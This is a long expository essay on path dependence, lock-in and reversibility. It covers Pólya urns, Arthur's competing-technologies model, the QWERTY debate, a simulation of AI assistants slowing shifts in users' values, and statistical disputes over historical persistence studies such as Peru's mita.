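# Path dependence and reversibility in changes to human minds and institutions

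## What makes a change hard to undo

A process is path dependent when a different order of early events would have led to a different outcome. Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a change and its effects, including what undoing them requires and who can do it. Economists, political scientists, ecologists and philosophers use both ideas to study how the past limits the future, in subjects as different as typewriter keyboards, health insurance and melting ice sheets.

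Changes to minds and institutions can be hard to undo because people rely on both to recognize that a change was a mistake and to correct it. An institution here means a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a state or a firm. A drug or implant that alters how someone thinks may also alter that person's view of whether to stop using it, and software that takes over part of a court's work may leave the court less able to judge the software. It is partly an empirical question whether cognitive enhancement (any intervention meant to raise mental capacities above a person's or the species' usual level) or the use of artificial intelligence in institutions could produce changes that nobody ever reverses. The answer also depends on what "never reversed" means, and writers on the subject use it to mean different things.

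### Weak and strong path dependence

Scott Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) traces the concept to a 1985 article by the economist Paul David. The original idea was that a small early advantage, or a few minor random shocks, could alter the course of history. The term became less precise as its use spread. Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found that clear definitions were rare and that writers switched between two quite different claims, often without saying which they meant.

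The weak claim is that what happened earlier affects what can happen later. Pierson borrows an example from Andrew Abbott, in which a group has organised 40 per cent of its potential members. Whether that figure is a triumph or a collapse depends on whether it used to be 10 per cent or 100. The weak claim is true of nearly everything, and it doesn't imply that anyone is stuck. An early event can even matter because people react against it and go the other way.

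The strong claim is that early events shut off later alternatives. Pierson takes it from Margaret Levi, for whom path dependence means that once a country has started down a track, turning back is very hard. She compares this to climbing a tree, where a climber can clamber across to another branch but tends to follow the one she began on. Pierson attributes the difficulty to self-reinforcement. Each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely or more rewarding, so switching to an alternative that was once plausible gets harder over time.

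American health insurance illustrates both claims. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, retells the story from Jacob Hacker's research. Franklin Roosevelt won public pensions but not national health care. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but left them free to add benefits, and some began to offer health cover. Workers came to expect it, more employers followed, and an industry grew up whose customers were firms rather than individuals. To support the weak claim, it is enough that wartime wage controls still mark the system. The strong claim needs the later steps, in which each new employer plan made the alternatives less attractive. (Page thinks "increasing returns" too simple a label even here, since costs that fell on the alternatives did a good deal of the work.)

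Page adds two cautions. First, history can matter at every moment without mattering in the long run. Whether someone opened a window an hour ago affects the temperature of a heated room tonight but not next week, because the thermostat will have brought the room back to its set temperature. Evidence that the past shaped the present therefore does not show that it will shape the distant future, and historians can usually supply only evidence about the present. Second, some processes depend on how many times each kind of event has happened but not on the order. Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order matters. This fits the definition given above, though Pierson and many others use the term for both.

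### Three definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future often use a stronger term, lock-in. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses it to help classify existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-run potential. Losing that potential means getting "locked into a bad set of futures", whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. Ord describes key features of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". Lock-in in this sense concerns whether people are able to change those features, which is close to what most people would take the word to mean.

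*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in by probability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Suppose ten constitutions each have a one-in-ten chance of governing a country in the far future, and then an event leaves two of them sharing 98 per cent of the probability. That event was a lock-in, even though nobody yet knows which of the two will win. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random.

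The two definitions differ on rulers who could change course but never will. Suppose a council of nine has sole power to amend a country's constitution and could remove any article by a vote. The members approve of every article and choose successors who do too. Under Ord's wording, whether the constitution is locked in depends on whose ability to change it one has in mind, since change is almost impossible for ordinary citizens but easy for the council. Under the probability definition, it is locked in, provided that the outcome was open before the council took power and is predictable now.

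Finnveden and his Forethought co-authors reject the ability test for this sort of reason. Applying it requires deciding which beings count and what options they have, which becomes very hard if someone has created beings to dislike certain changes. They also concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains willing to. Most people would want to call only the rash decision a lock-in. I think failing to make that distinction is a drawback, though a smaller one than having no verdict on the council.

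In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill treats rulers who could change things but won't as a central case that any concept of lock-in must cover. He considers calling a state of society locked in whenever it is very likely to persist, but finds this definition both too broad and too narrow. It would include a pleasant, ordinary utopia that lasts for thousands of years, at least if described loosely enough, though few people would call that locked in. It might also exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its condition keeps changing. He thinks the probability definition is the best available, but notes that it doesn't settle how large a fall in uncertainty must be. In a footnote, he adds that the term "lock-in" confused readers of his drafts and may lead people to underrate changes that fall short of it.

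He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which describes an effect that could easily not have occurred, will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. The council's constitution may well qualify. A national flag that the council fixes for all time would not, even though almost no uncertainty about the flag remains, because the choice of flag doesn't affect how valuable the future is.

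The word "lock-in" is still useful for an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. MacAskill's phrase has a much stricter requirement, that the change last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. No clinical trial or national archive covers that much time, so such evidence can bear on how changes become entrenched, but only indirectly on whether any of them would last that long.

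### Degrees of reversal

Environmental researchers have paid more attention to reversibility than these authors have, but they also use the vocabulary loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that make substantive use of the words and found that 74.7 per cent never define them. It also found two senses in use. A change can be irreversible relative to a timescale that people care about, as when an ice sheet would regrow but not within any period relevant to policy, or it can be categorically irreversible, as extinction is. In the relative sense, whether a change counts as irreversible depends on the timescale chosen. Two influential climate studies distinguish a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

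Aviel Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system functions. Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the change, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Whether a substitute exists depends partly on values, because someone who cares only about function will accept a replacement that someone attached to the original will not. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh distinguishes further senses of reversibility for brain implants, and these matter for the clinical cases.

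How hard a change is to undo also depends on who is trying to undo it, so calling a change reversible is incomplete without specifying who could reverse it. A small court that has let its last experienced clerk go may be unable to train another, while the ministry that funds it could do so within a year or two. The change is then close to irreversible for the court but easy for the ministry to reverse.

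People can also remove the cause of a harm without undoing its effects. Page gives the example of laws that barred women from voting. Such a ban affects how women see themselves in relation to men, and repealing it does not undo everything it did. Similarly, switching off a device or canceling a contract does not necessarily restore the earlier situation.

The council of nine also shows the difference between a change that nobody can undo and one that nobody will undo. The two may look identical within a single decade. Showing that nobody can reverse a change involves examining costs, skills and materials, while showing that nobody will requires predicting what people will want, including people who grew up after the change and may want what they do because of it.

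### Four conditions for reversal

These distinctions suggest a checklist. To reverse a harmful change on purpose, a person must notice the harm, want to undo the change, be able to undo it, and be permitted to, meaning that nobody stops the attempt. The checklist is useful because any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. It is a working tool rather than a theory, and luck can reverse a change even when none of the conditions holds.

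In a hypothetical case, a regional court buys software that drafts its judgments, and judges read, correct and sign each draft. Ten years later, the drafts in eviction cases give too little weight to the tenants' evidence.

The judges may not notice the change, because they compare each new draft with earlier judgments that the same software drafted. Nobody kept a sample of judgments that clerks drafted without the software for comparison. The judges would be troubled if they knew, and they could go back, since their clerks can still draft and no rule forbids it.

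The judges might also notice the pattern and not want to change. When a visiting academic points it out, they reply that the old judgments were sentimental and the new ones are sound. They may be right, or perhaps they learnt the trade from the drafts and now think a good judgment is one that resembles them. They might also agree with the academic about the tenants but keep using the drafts because they like getting home by six.

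Suppose instead that the judges notice the problem and want to stop using the software, but cannot. The experienced clerks have retired. The court took on twice as many cases because the software made that possible, and returning to drafting by hand would now make every litigant wait several years. The remedy in this case is money and training, which would not have helped judges who saw no problem.

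Finally, the court may have the clerks, the time and the desire to stop using the system, but not be allowed to. A statute may require every court in the region to use it, or the ministry may refuse to release the court from the contract.

The conditions interact. A court that sees no harm has no reason to keep its clerks in practice, so a failure to notice can turn into an inability to act. It is also not enough for different people to meet the conditions separately. Tenants may notice the harm and want it undone while only the ministry has the means, and then reversal depends on whether the tenants can make the ministry listen. Comparing the checklist with the three definitions also shows why the council was a hard case. Ord's phrase "almost impossible to change" fits failures of ability and permission, but the council fails the second condition, wanting, which a test of ability doesn't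 cover.

### When the change alters the judge

For most physical changes, the first two conditions are met automatically. A badly designed bridge does not affect the engineer's opinion of bridges. If it cracks, she can see the crack, and she wants it fixed as much as she would have before the bridge was built.

A change to a mind can be hard to undo because it can also change the standards by which the person judges it. A man might take a drug that sharpens his concentration and dulls his interest in his friends. A year later his doctor asks whether he would like to stop, and he says no, because he has never been happier with his work. The man who first took the drug might have been appalled by the result, but he was not necessarily the better judge. Education also changes what people care about, and we don't expect a graduate to defer to the opinions she held at eleven. Satisfaction after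 a change and dissatisfaction before it are therefore both weak evidence about whether the change was good.

MacAskill's Forethought essay considers people who could choose their own preferences directly. Someone might choose to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that preference. Because the second preference protects the first, such a person might remain fully able to reverse the change but never do so.

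Institutions can reach a similar position without anyone directly altering a brain, because they select and train the people who will later assess them. A court, for example, may hire clerks who work well with its software and later promote some of them to judge. This process may weaken the capacity to dissent, which is the ability to form, voice and act on an objection to the arrangement one lives under. Censorship stops people from voicing objections, while a gradual change in training may keep objections from forming, and an outsider who counts complaints will find very few in either case. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to keep an institution faithful to its founding values for millions of years. Ordinary recruitment is far less exact, but it also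 affects whether people want to reverse a change.

Permanence is not bad in itself. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and almost everyone hopes that this change is permanent. People could still undo it, since laboratories in the United States and Russia hold the virus. It lasts because the second and fourth conditions fail: hardly anyone wants the disease back, and a great many people would stop anyone who did.

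The general reason for caution about irreversible steps is that people may later learn something that makes them wish they had waited. Decision theorists discuss this as option value. The reason is weaker when there is little left to learn, as with smallpox, and stronger when the step changes who will do the learning. It can also favour some kinds of permanence. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that people might want to make basic human rights last for a very long time, and that it could be good for an institution to withstand everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

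## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing change

Self-reinforcement is hard to study from history alone because history happens only once. But a researcher can run a mathematical model many times from the same starting point, see how much the outcomes differ, and work out which features of the process keep them apart.

### Drawing balls from an urn

The simplest example is a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4.

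Neither colour takes over. Each new ball changes the share of reds less as the number of balls grows, so the share eventually settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Pierson points out that a hundred trials would probably give a hundred different results.

Pierson calls sequence crucial in such a process because early draws have much larger effects than later ones. Changing the first added ball from blue to red would raise the expected final share of red from 1/3 to 2/3, whereas changing the hundredth would raise it by only about one percentage point. Page argues, however, that the urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour it holds, not on the order in which they were added. Three reds followed by a blue leave the urn in the same state as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20.

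The result is very different if the chance of drawing a colour is instead proportional to the square of its count. After a first red, the odds on another are 4 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 16 to 1. With reinforcement this strong, all draws are eventually of one colour, and in 54 per cent of runs the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn. Pierson suspects that processes with just two possible end states are closer to most social cases than the basic urn is.

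Both urns have increasing returns, meaning that drawing a colour makes that colour more likely next time. Page proves with two counterexamples that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for the long-run outcome to depend on history, though many writers treat them as the cause of path dependence.

To show that increasing returns are not necessary, he starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing a red adds a maroon, and drawing a maroon adds a red. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Every draw makes the drawn colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But if each pair is treated as a single colour, the result is a Pólya urn again, and the split between the two pairs can settle at any ratio. The colours in a pair support each other, as a court system and a legal profession might.

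To show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, he starts with an urn containing one maroon ball and two brown balls. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share because maroon is in the minority. Drawing a brown ball adds a batch of brown balls, and the batches grow over time. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown ends up with almost the whole urn in every run.

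Page also thinks that people who study history neglect the Ergodic Theorem. Suppose that a system has a finite number of possible states, that the rules for moving between them never change, and that some route leads from every state to every other, however unlikely. In the long run, the system will then spend the same fraction of its time in each state whatever its early history was. Anyone who claims that an early event will matter forever has to deny one of these conditions, and it isn't enough to say that the way back is improbable. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, though, and Page accepts that in a system with very many states it may take too long for the prediction to mean anything. Changes to minds and constitutions may break the condition that the rules stay the same, because they can alter how people respond to everything that happens afterwards.

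### Two technologies in one market

The economist W. Brian Arthur replaced the balls with people who have preferences, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the article that made the argument famous, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In his model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. People choose one at a time, each takes whichever pays more at that moment, and nobody switches afterwards. There are two types of adopter in equal numbers. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types naturally prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff from each rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. These payoffs, with made-up numbers, fit the model:

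| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-types | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-types | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

Only the order in which the two types arrive is random. At first R-types take A and S-types take B, so A's lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. Suppose several S-types arrive together and B gets 21 adopters ahead. The next R-type chooses B, because the 2.1 gained from B's larger following outweighs a natural preference for A worth 2. From then on both types choose B. Likewise, if A gets 21 ahead, both types choose A from then on. These thresholds are called absorbing barriers, because the walk cannot leave once it reaches one. It reaches one or the other with probability one, and with these numbers that takes 441 choices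 on average.

An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. Stronger preferences on one side change the odds but don't determine the winner. If R-types preferred A by 3 rather than 2, B would need a lead of 31 before they chose it, and A's chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 60 per cent. The winner need not be the better technology. B might have improved faster with use and still lose because too few people used it early on.

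Arthur concludes that when a government wants to keep two such technologies in use, such as road and rail freight, a small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind has no effect, while a large one shifts the whole market to it. He adds in the 1989 article that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

These results depend on how payoffs change as more people adopt a technology. If each technology gets less attractive with wider use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, the barriers push the walk back towards the middle. The two technologies end up with equal shares, and the effects of early chance events average out. Even with increasing returns, both can survive if the gains from wider use eventually level off.

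### The keyboard dispute

Paul David's 1985 article made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of this kind of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. Remington produced about a thousand of these machines, employers bought them, typists learnt the layout, schools taught it and rival manufacturers copied it. The layout stayed even after jamming ceased to be a problem. In 1932 August Dvorak introduced an alternative that was reportedly 35 per cent faster, but few people adopted it. David emphasized that manufacturers could convert a machine cheaply, while retraining a typist remained expensive. If he was right, the typists' skill was the hardest part of the system to reverse.

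In 1990 two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argued that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. A favourable wartime trial by the US Navy had weak controls and probably involved Dvorak himself, and a 1956 test for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists to use his layout. If QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, its survival shows that an early choice can persist, but it doesn't show that the choice left anyone worse off.

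In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people come to regret the choice, but it was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have arranged to take it, but didn't. They regard only the third degree as an economic failure, and they think it is rare because an investor who sees a better path can accept losses at first and profit later, with the help of patents, property rights and capital markets.

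David replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and implies nothing about whether the result is efficient. Pierson argues that second-degree cases may be of no use to policymakers, who could not have known better, but matter a great deal for explaining why societies diverged. They also matter for reversibility, since a choice that was sensible at the time can still be very hard to undo. Pierson also notes that investors correct mistakes only when they can collect the gains. Nobody can patent a constitution, and financial markets cannot operate without working institutions. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on keyboards, where the supposed loss is in doubt, but their argument for why markets correct such mistakes is weak for institutions.

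### When everyone would gain by moving

People can also stay with an inferior arrangement that they could leave quite easily. Let x be the share of users on an old standard. The old standard gives each of its users a benefit of x, and a new one gives each of its users (1 − x) + 0.2, so the new one is better by 0.2 when the two are equally popular.

| Share who have moved | Payoff from the old standard | Payoff from the new standard |
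|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.2 |

While everyone uses the old standard, each person gets a payoff of 1, and anyone who moves alone gets 0.2. Nobody gains by moving until 40 per cent have moved. After that, each person who moves gains, so the rest follow. If everyone moves together, each person gets 1.2. In a gradual move, even those on the new standard are worse off than they were at the start until 80 per cent have moved. This is one reason to fix a date for everyone to switch, as Sweden did when it changed its driving side on a single morning in 1967.

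Users in this position are in a coordination trap. A government that everyone trusted to set a date for switching could end the trap in a day. Without one, users might stay in it for decades, and an observer could easily but wrongly conclude that the old standard was irreversible.

Other obstacles would remain even if everyone could coordinate perfectly. Suppose the skills needed for the new standard have died out, so each person who switches loses 3 once, in retraining. With a gain of 0.2 a year, they would need 15 years to make up the loss, and many people would reasonably keep the old standard. If nobody is left who can teach the skills, the change may be impossible however much people spend on it.

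Suppose instead that years of use have given people a taste for the old standard worth an extra 0.3 to each person. A coordinated move would now take everyone from 1.3 to 1.2, so they would vote against it, and setting a date for the move would not help. By their original tastes, the move would still be an improvement of 0.2. Arthur's model leaves out this possibility because its adopters' natural preferences never change.

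### Why politics has fewer correctives

Pierson borrows Arthur's list of four things that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that help to fulfil themselves. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions have all four. People adapt to the rules they live under, and North observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

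Pierson thinks that politics reinforces itself even more than markets do, for four reasons. Political action usually works only when many people join in, so they tend to back the party or movement that others already back. Politics also has many binding rules, and citizens can't switch tax codes the way customers switch shops. Those who win power can use it to change the rules and win more power. Finally, politics is complex and opaque. When unemployment falls, it is hard to tell which policy was responsible, so mistaken beliefs about what works can survive for a long time.

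He adds that the forces which correct mistakes in markets are weaker in politics. Citizens seldom leave a badly run state for another the way customers leave a badly run firm for its competitors. Politicians who face an election in three years gain little from a reform whose benefits take twenty years to appear. Designers of political institutions also tend to deliberately make them hard to change, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority.

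These are reasons to expect self-reinforcement in politics rather than measurements of it, and politics also has tendencies that counteract it. Page suggests that a victory for one side can make the other try harder. He models this with an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Early draws still affect what happens next, but the shares always end up equal. A country whose parties alternate in office may resemble this urn more than Pólya's.

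### Assistants that learn their users' values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in July, models a technology that can change what its users value. It simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Unlike the Lock-in Hypothesis, a model of feedback between chatbots and people's beliefs, this model doesn't use data from real users.

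The model represents each person's values as a list of 60 numbers. At every step, four influences change these numbers: small random variation, a pull towards the average values of the person's acquaintances, a pull towards whatever values best suit current social conditions, and a pull towards the assistant's record of what the person values. The assistant updates this record gradually, so it reflects the person's past values. The researchers call the strength of the last pull "alignment strength", although it measures how much the assistant influences its user.

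When social conditions drift steadily in one direction, people's values lag behind. For one user and one assistant, the lag in steps is (a + u) / (u × w), where a is the assistant's influence, u is the rate at which it updates its record, and w is the rate at which the user learns from conditions. With the default settings of a = 0.1, u = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. The assistant adds less to the lag when it updates its record faster.

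In one extension of the model, social conditions partly follow public opinion, as they would if institutions responded to it. If institutions respond as fast as users learn, society changes half as fast as it would under outside pressures alone, and a third as fast with assistants at the default settings.

The researchers also prove a theorem about convergence among groups whose circumstances call for different values. They hold conditions constant and vary the strength of social influence. When it is very weak, each group arrives at the values that suit it, but when it is very strong, everyone converges on the average, which may suit nobody. For example, if two groups have ideal values of +1 and −1, and social influence is as strong as learning, they end up at +1/3 and −1/3. The assistants don't affect this result, because in unchanging conditions their records catch up with their users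 and the pull disappears. In another extension, developers train every assistant towards one fixed set of values, which does draw the two groups together, even if their members never meet.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the slow adjustment as "value lock-in", but they also prove that the effects of any temporary shock eventually die away. After a sudden change in conditions, the formulas imply that the gap shrinks by 63 per cent about every 46 steps at the default settings, and about every 130 steps if the assistant has five times as much influence. One simulation appears to show strongly influenced users stuck with outdated values, but it ends 120 steps after the shock. If its other settings were the defaults, it stopped before they had time to recover. For any given conditions the basic model also has only one resting point, so populations with different histories end up in the same place.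 This is delay rather than lock-in. (The researchers mention that several resting points become possible if people ignore those whose values differ too much from their own.)

Highly connected people can spread the delay. In a random network, giving a tenth of the population assistants with outdated records worsens the whole population's adjustment by about a tenth. If a few people have many connections and they are the ones with outdated assistants, the effect is far larger, because each person's lag affects the population's adjustment in proportion to how central that person is in the network.

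The model's simplifications limit what it can show about permanence. It follows the same people throughout, so it cannot cover generational change, and all of them have assistants with the same settings. It also assumes that whatever society is moving towards is worth adapting to. The researchers acknowledge that attachment to older values could be a safeguard if a society began to abandon protections for human rights, but in their model it would count only as a failure to adapt.

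### From a model to a real case

Models like these can show that lock-in follows from certain conditions, but not that a real market or government meets them. A dominant position is weak evidence by itself. In the basic Pólya urn, one colour ends up with more than 90 per cent of the balls in one run out of five, even though both colours continue to be drawn. A technology with 90 per cent of its market might have got there through mild reinforcement and luck, through reinforcement strong enough to shut out its rivals, or by being better. An investigator who can observe only one history needs other evidence, such as how much each new adopter raised the payoff for the next and whether those gains levelled off.

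In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science is stuck with inferior theories because researchers keep making small improvements to the ones they have. He compares this to an algorithm that walks downhill and stops in the nearest valley, and supports the comparison with historical cases. His equations assign every possible scientific framework a score, with lower scores being better. The argument depends on these scores, but nobody can measure them for frameworks that no one has developed.

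Permanence in these models also depends on what they leave out. The barriers in Arthur's market are absorbing because no third technology arrives and nobody replaces what they bought. Real institutions face wars, new rivals and successors with other ideas, and only historical evidence can show how often they survive.

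## Historical evidence on institutions that lasted or were reversed

Most of the quantitative evidence on how long the effects of institutions last comes from persistence studies. *History Never Really Says Goodbye* (Arroyo Abad and Maurer, 2021) uses the term for research that applies statistical methods for identifying causes to link something in the past to later economic or political conditions. A researcher finds an old law, raid or massacre that affected some places but not others nearby, then compares those places today. If they were alike beforehand, any difference now measures the lasting effect.

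Places differ for many reasons, so to isolate an institution's effect, researchers look for borders that officials drew without regard to local prosperity, or for older records showing that the two sides of a border were once alike. A sound comparison can show that an institution's effects lasted, but not that the institution itself survived. In the best-known cases, it ended long ago.

### Forced labour, slave raids and pogroms

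From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities in Peru and Bolivia ran a system of forced labour called the mita. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the system's boundary. She used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are the same on both sides, and where tax and population records from just before 1573 show no difference. Households inside the boundary now consume about 25 per cent less than those outside it, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher.

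Dell traces the gap to land ownership. The colonial state discouraged haciendas, large estates with an attached workforce, inside the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Landowners outside it had secure titles and the political connections to get roads built. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding in the former mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles. Dell offers the link between secure landowners and better public services as a hypothesis. If she is right, the harm outlasted the mita because of what later governments did and failed to do.

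Early in the African slave trade, slavers took people mainly through wars and state raids, but as the trade went on, people began to kidnap, trick and sell their own friends and relatives. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2009) tests whether this created a culture of mistrust that outlasted the trade. It matches estimates of how many people each ethnic group lost to the trade between 1400 and 1900 with a 2005 survey of Africans' attitudes, and finds that people from the groups that lost the most were less trusting.

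Poor courts and policing could also explain this mistrust, since people have good reason to be wary where nobody punishes fraud. To separate the two explanations, Nunn and Wantchekon studied people who live outside their ancestors' home region, and who therefore share local courts with their neighbours but not ancestry. Most of the effect depended on people's ancestry rather than on where they lived, which suggests that it works through norms and beliefs.

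*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtlaender and Voth, 2011) compares events separated by the longest gap, nearly six centuries. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns blamed their Jewish neighbors for the plague and murdered them, while other towns had no such attacks. The towns with plague-era pogroms later had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. They also deported a higher proportion of their Jews after 1933, and their residents sent more letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The published version (2012) adds that the pattern was weaker in cities with much trade or immigration, so contact with outsiders may be one of the factors that weaken inherited attitudes.

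### Neighbouring places resemble each other

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many such findings could be statistical accidents. Places close together tend to be alike in nearly everything. If one town is prosperous, the next probably is too, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Ordinary statistical tests that treat neighbouring towns as independent will show strong relationships where there are none.

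Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how often geographic patterns can produce false links between past and present. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one two unrelated values, one "historical" and one "modern". Both values varied smoothly across the map, as real data do. A standard test should find a significant link in about 5 per cent of such trials, but with no correction for location it found one in 38 per cent. In 8 per cent, the t-statistic, a measure of how far a result stands out from chance, was above 4, a level that researchers normally treat as overwhelming.

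They re-tested 30 persistence studies from leading journals, taking one main result from each. Their correction removes broad patterns across the map, such as a trend from north to south, and treats the data as a few large regions, usually four, rather than hundreds or thousands of separate observations. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. The table gives the p-values for the three studies above. A p-value is the chance of getting a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were really none, so a low value is evidence of a link.

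| Result re-tested | As first published | With a simple control for latitude and longitude | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

None of the three results is significant at the 5 per cent level after the full correction. The mita result loses significance once the test includes the simple control for latitude and longitude, so the data are not enough to distinguish an effect of the mita from a gradual change across the map. However, Conley and Kelly re-tested only household consumption. Dell had warned that her household survey was small, and she considered the census of children's heights more robust.

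The trust result holds up with a simple control for location but disappears with the full version, which includes separate terms for the Fon, Yoruba and Ibo regions of West Africa. Slavers took very many people from those regions, so the extra terms may have removed some of the real effect along with the noise. The pogrom result comes closest to holding up, though its p-value is 0.32 under a second, more cautious method.

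With only four regions, a result needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 to count as statistically significant, compared with about 2 in an ordinary test, so many real effects would fail. Conley and Kelly acknowledge this and conclude that the available data cannot show whether the legacies of history are overwhelming or trivial.

### Replies from defenders of persistence

In *Persistence*, Voth (2020), a co-author of the pogrom study, answers earlier versions of this criticism. He concedes that much of the literature is weak, especially papers that correlate some feature of the distant past with a modern outcome of a quite different kind. He has more confidence in studies that measure the same trait at both dates and can explain how it was passed on. In a German household survey, for example, adult children resemble their parents in how much they trust people and how willing they are to take risks.

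However, parents' attitudes account for only 7 to 11 per cent of the variation among their children, a correlation of about 0.3. With no other influence, the correlation would fall to about 0.002 (0.3⁵) after five generations. Voth thinks that surveys of two generations understate inheritance, since grandchildren resemble their grandparents more than this calculation implies. Even so, families alone could hardly have sustained a prejudice from 1349 to 1933. Neighbours, churches or local customs would have had to keep renewing it, which is the kind of self-reinforcement the urn models describe.

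The Peruvian case has a historical problem as well as a statistical one. In *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, Abad and Maurer (2025) describe their study of 500 indigenous settlements across Peru. They found that forced labour reduced the population of the affected settlements for about a century, after which the settlements recovered. They found no lasting difference in later measures, including literacy, landownership, roads and light visible at night. They also found no clear boundary, because colonial provinces were defined by groups of people rather than by territory, and settlements that supplied labour were mixed in with settlements that didn't. They report that Dell disagreed with their interpretation.

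Other work on forced labour in the Andes is just as divided. *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?* (2021) finds different surnames in the electoral roll on the two sides of the boundary, which suggests that the boundary was real. A study of a related system in Colombia, *Encomienda, the Colonial State, and Long-Run Development in Colombia* (2026), links colonial forced labour to better development today, because places that had it also got local governments centuries earlier than places that didn't. It seems safe to say that the mita did great damage while it lasted, but whether it still makes anyone poorer is unsettled.

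Agüero and Campanario (2023) may be the most useful paper on the mita for studying reversibility. They accept Dell's finding and report that the gap between mita and non-mita districts has grown over the past two decades, but that it has disappeared among the youngest and poorest households since Peru introduced cash transfers for the poor. The programme was national and unrelated to the mita. If they are right, an effect can last for two centuries simply because nobody has spent money on reducing it.

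### How long a regime's effect on opinion lasts

The division of Germany provides a shorter test with much better records. From 1949 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist state that promised to provide for them from birth to death. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people who are old, ill or out of work. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to choose the state, even after allowing for their lower incomes. The difference was greatest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under Communism.

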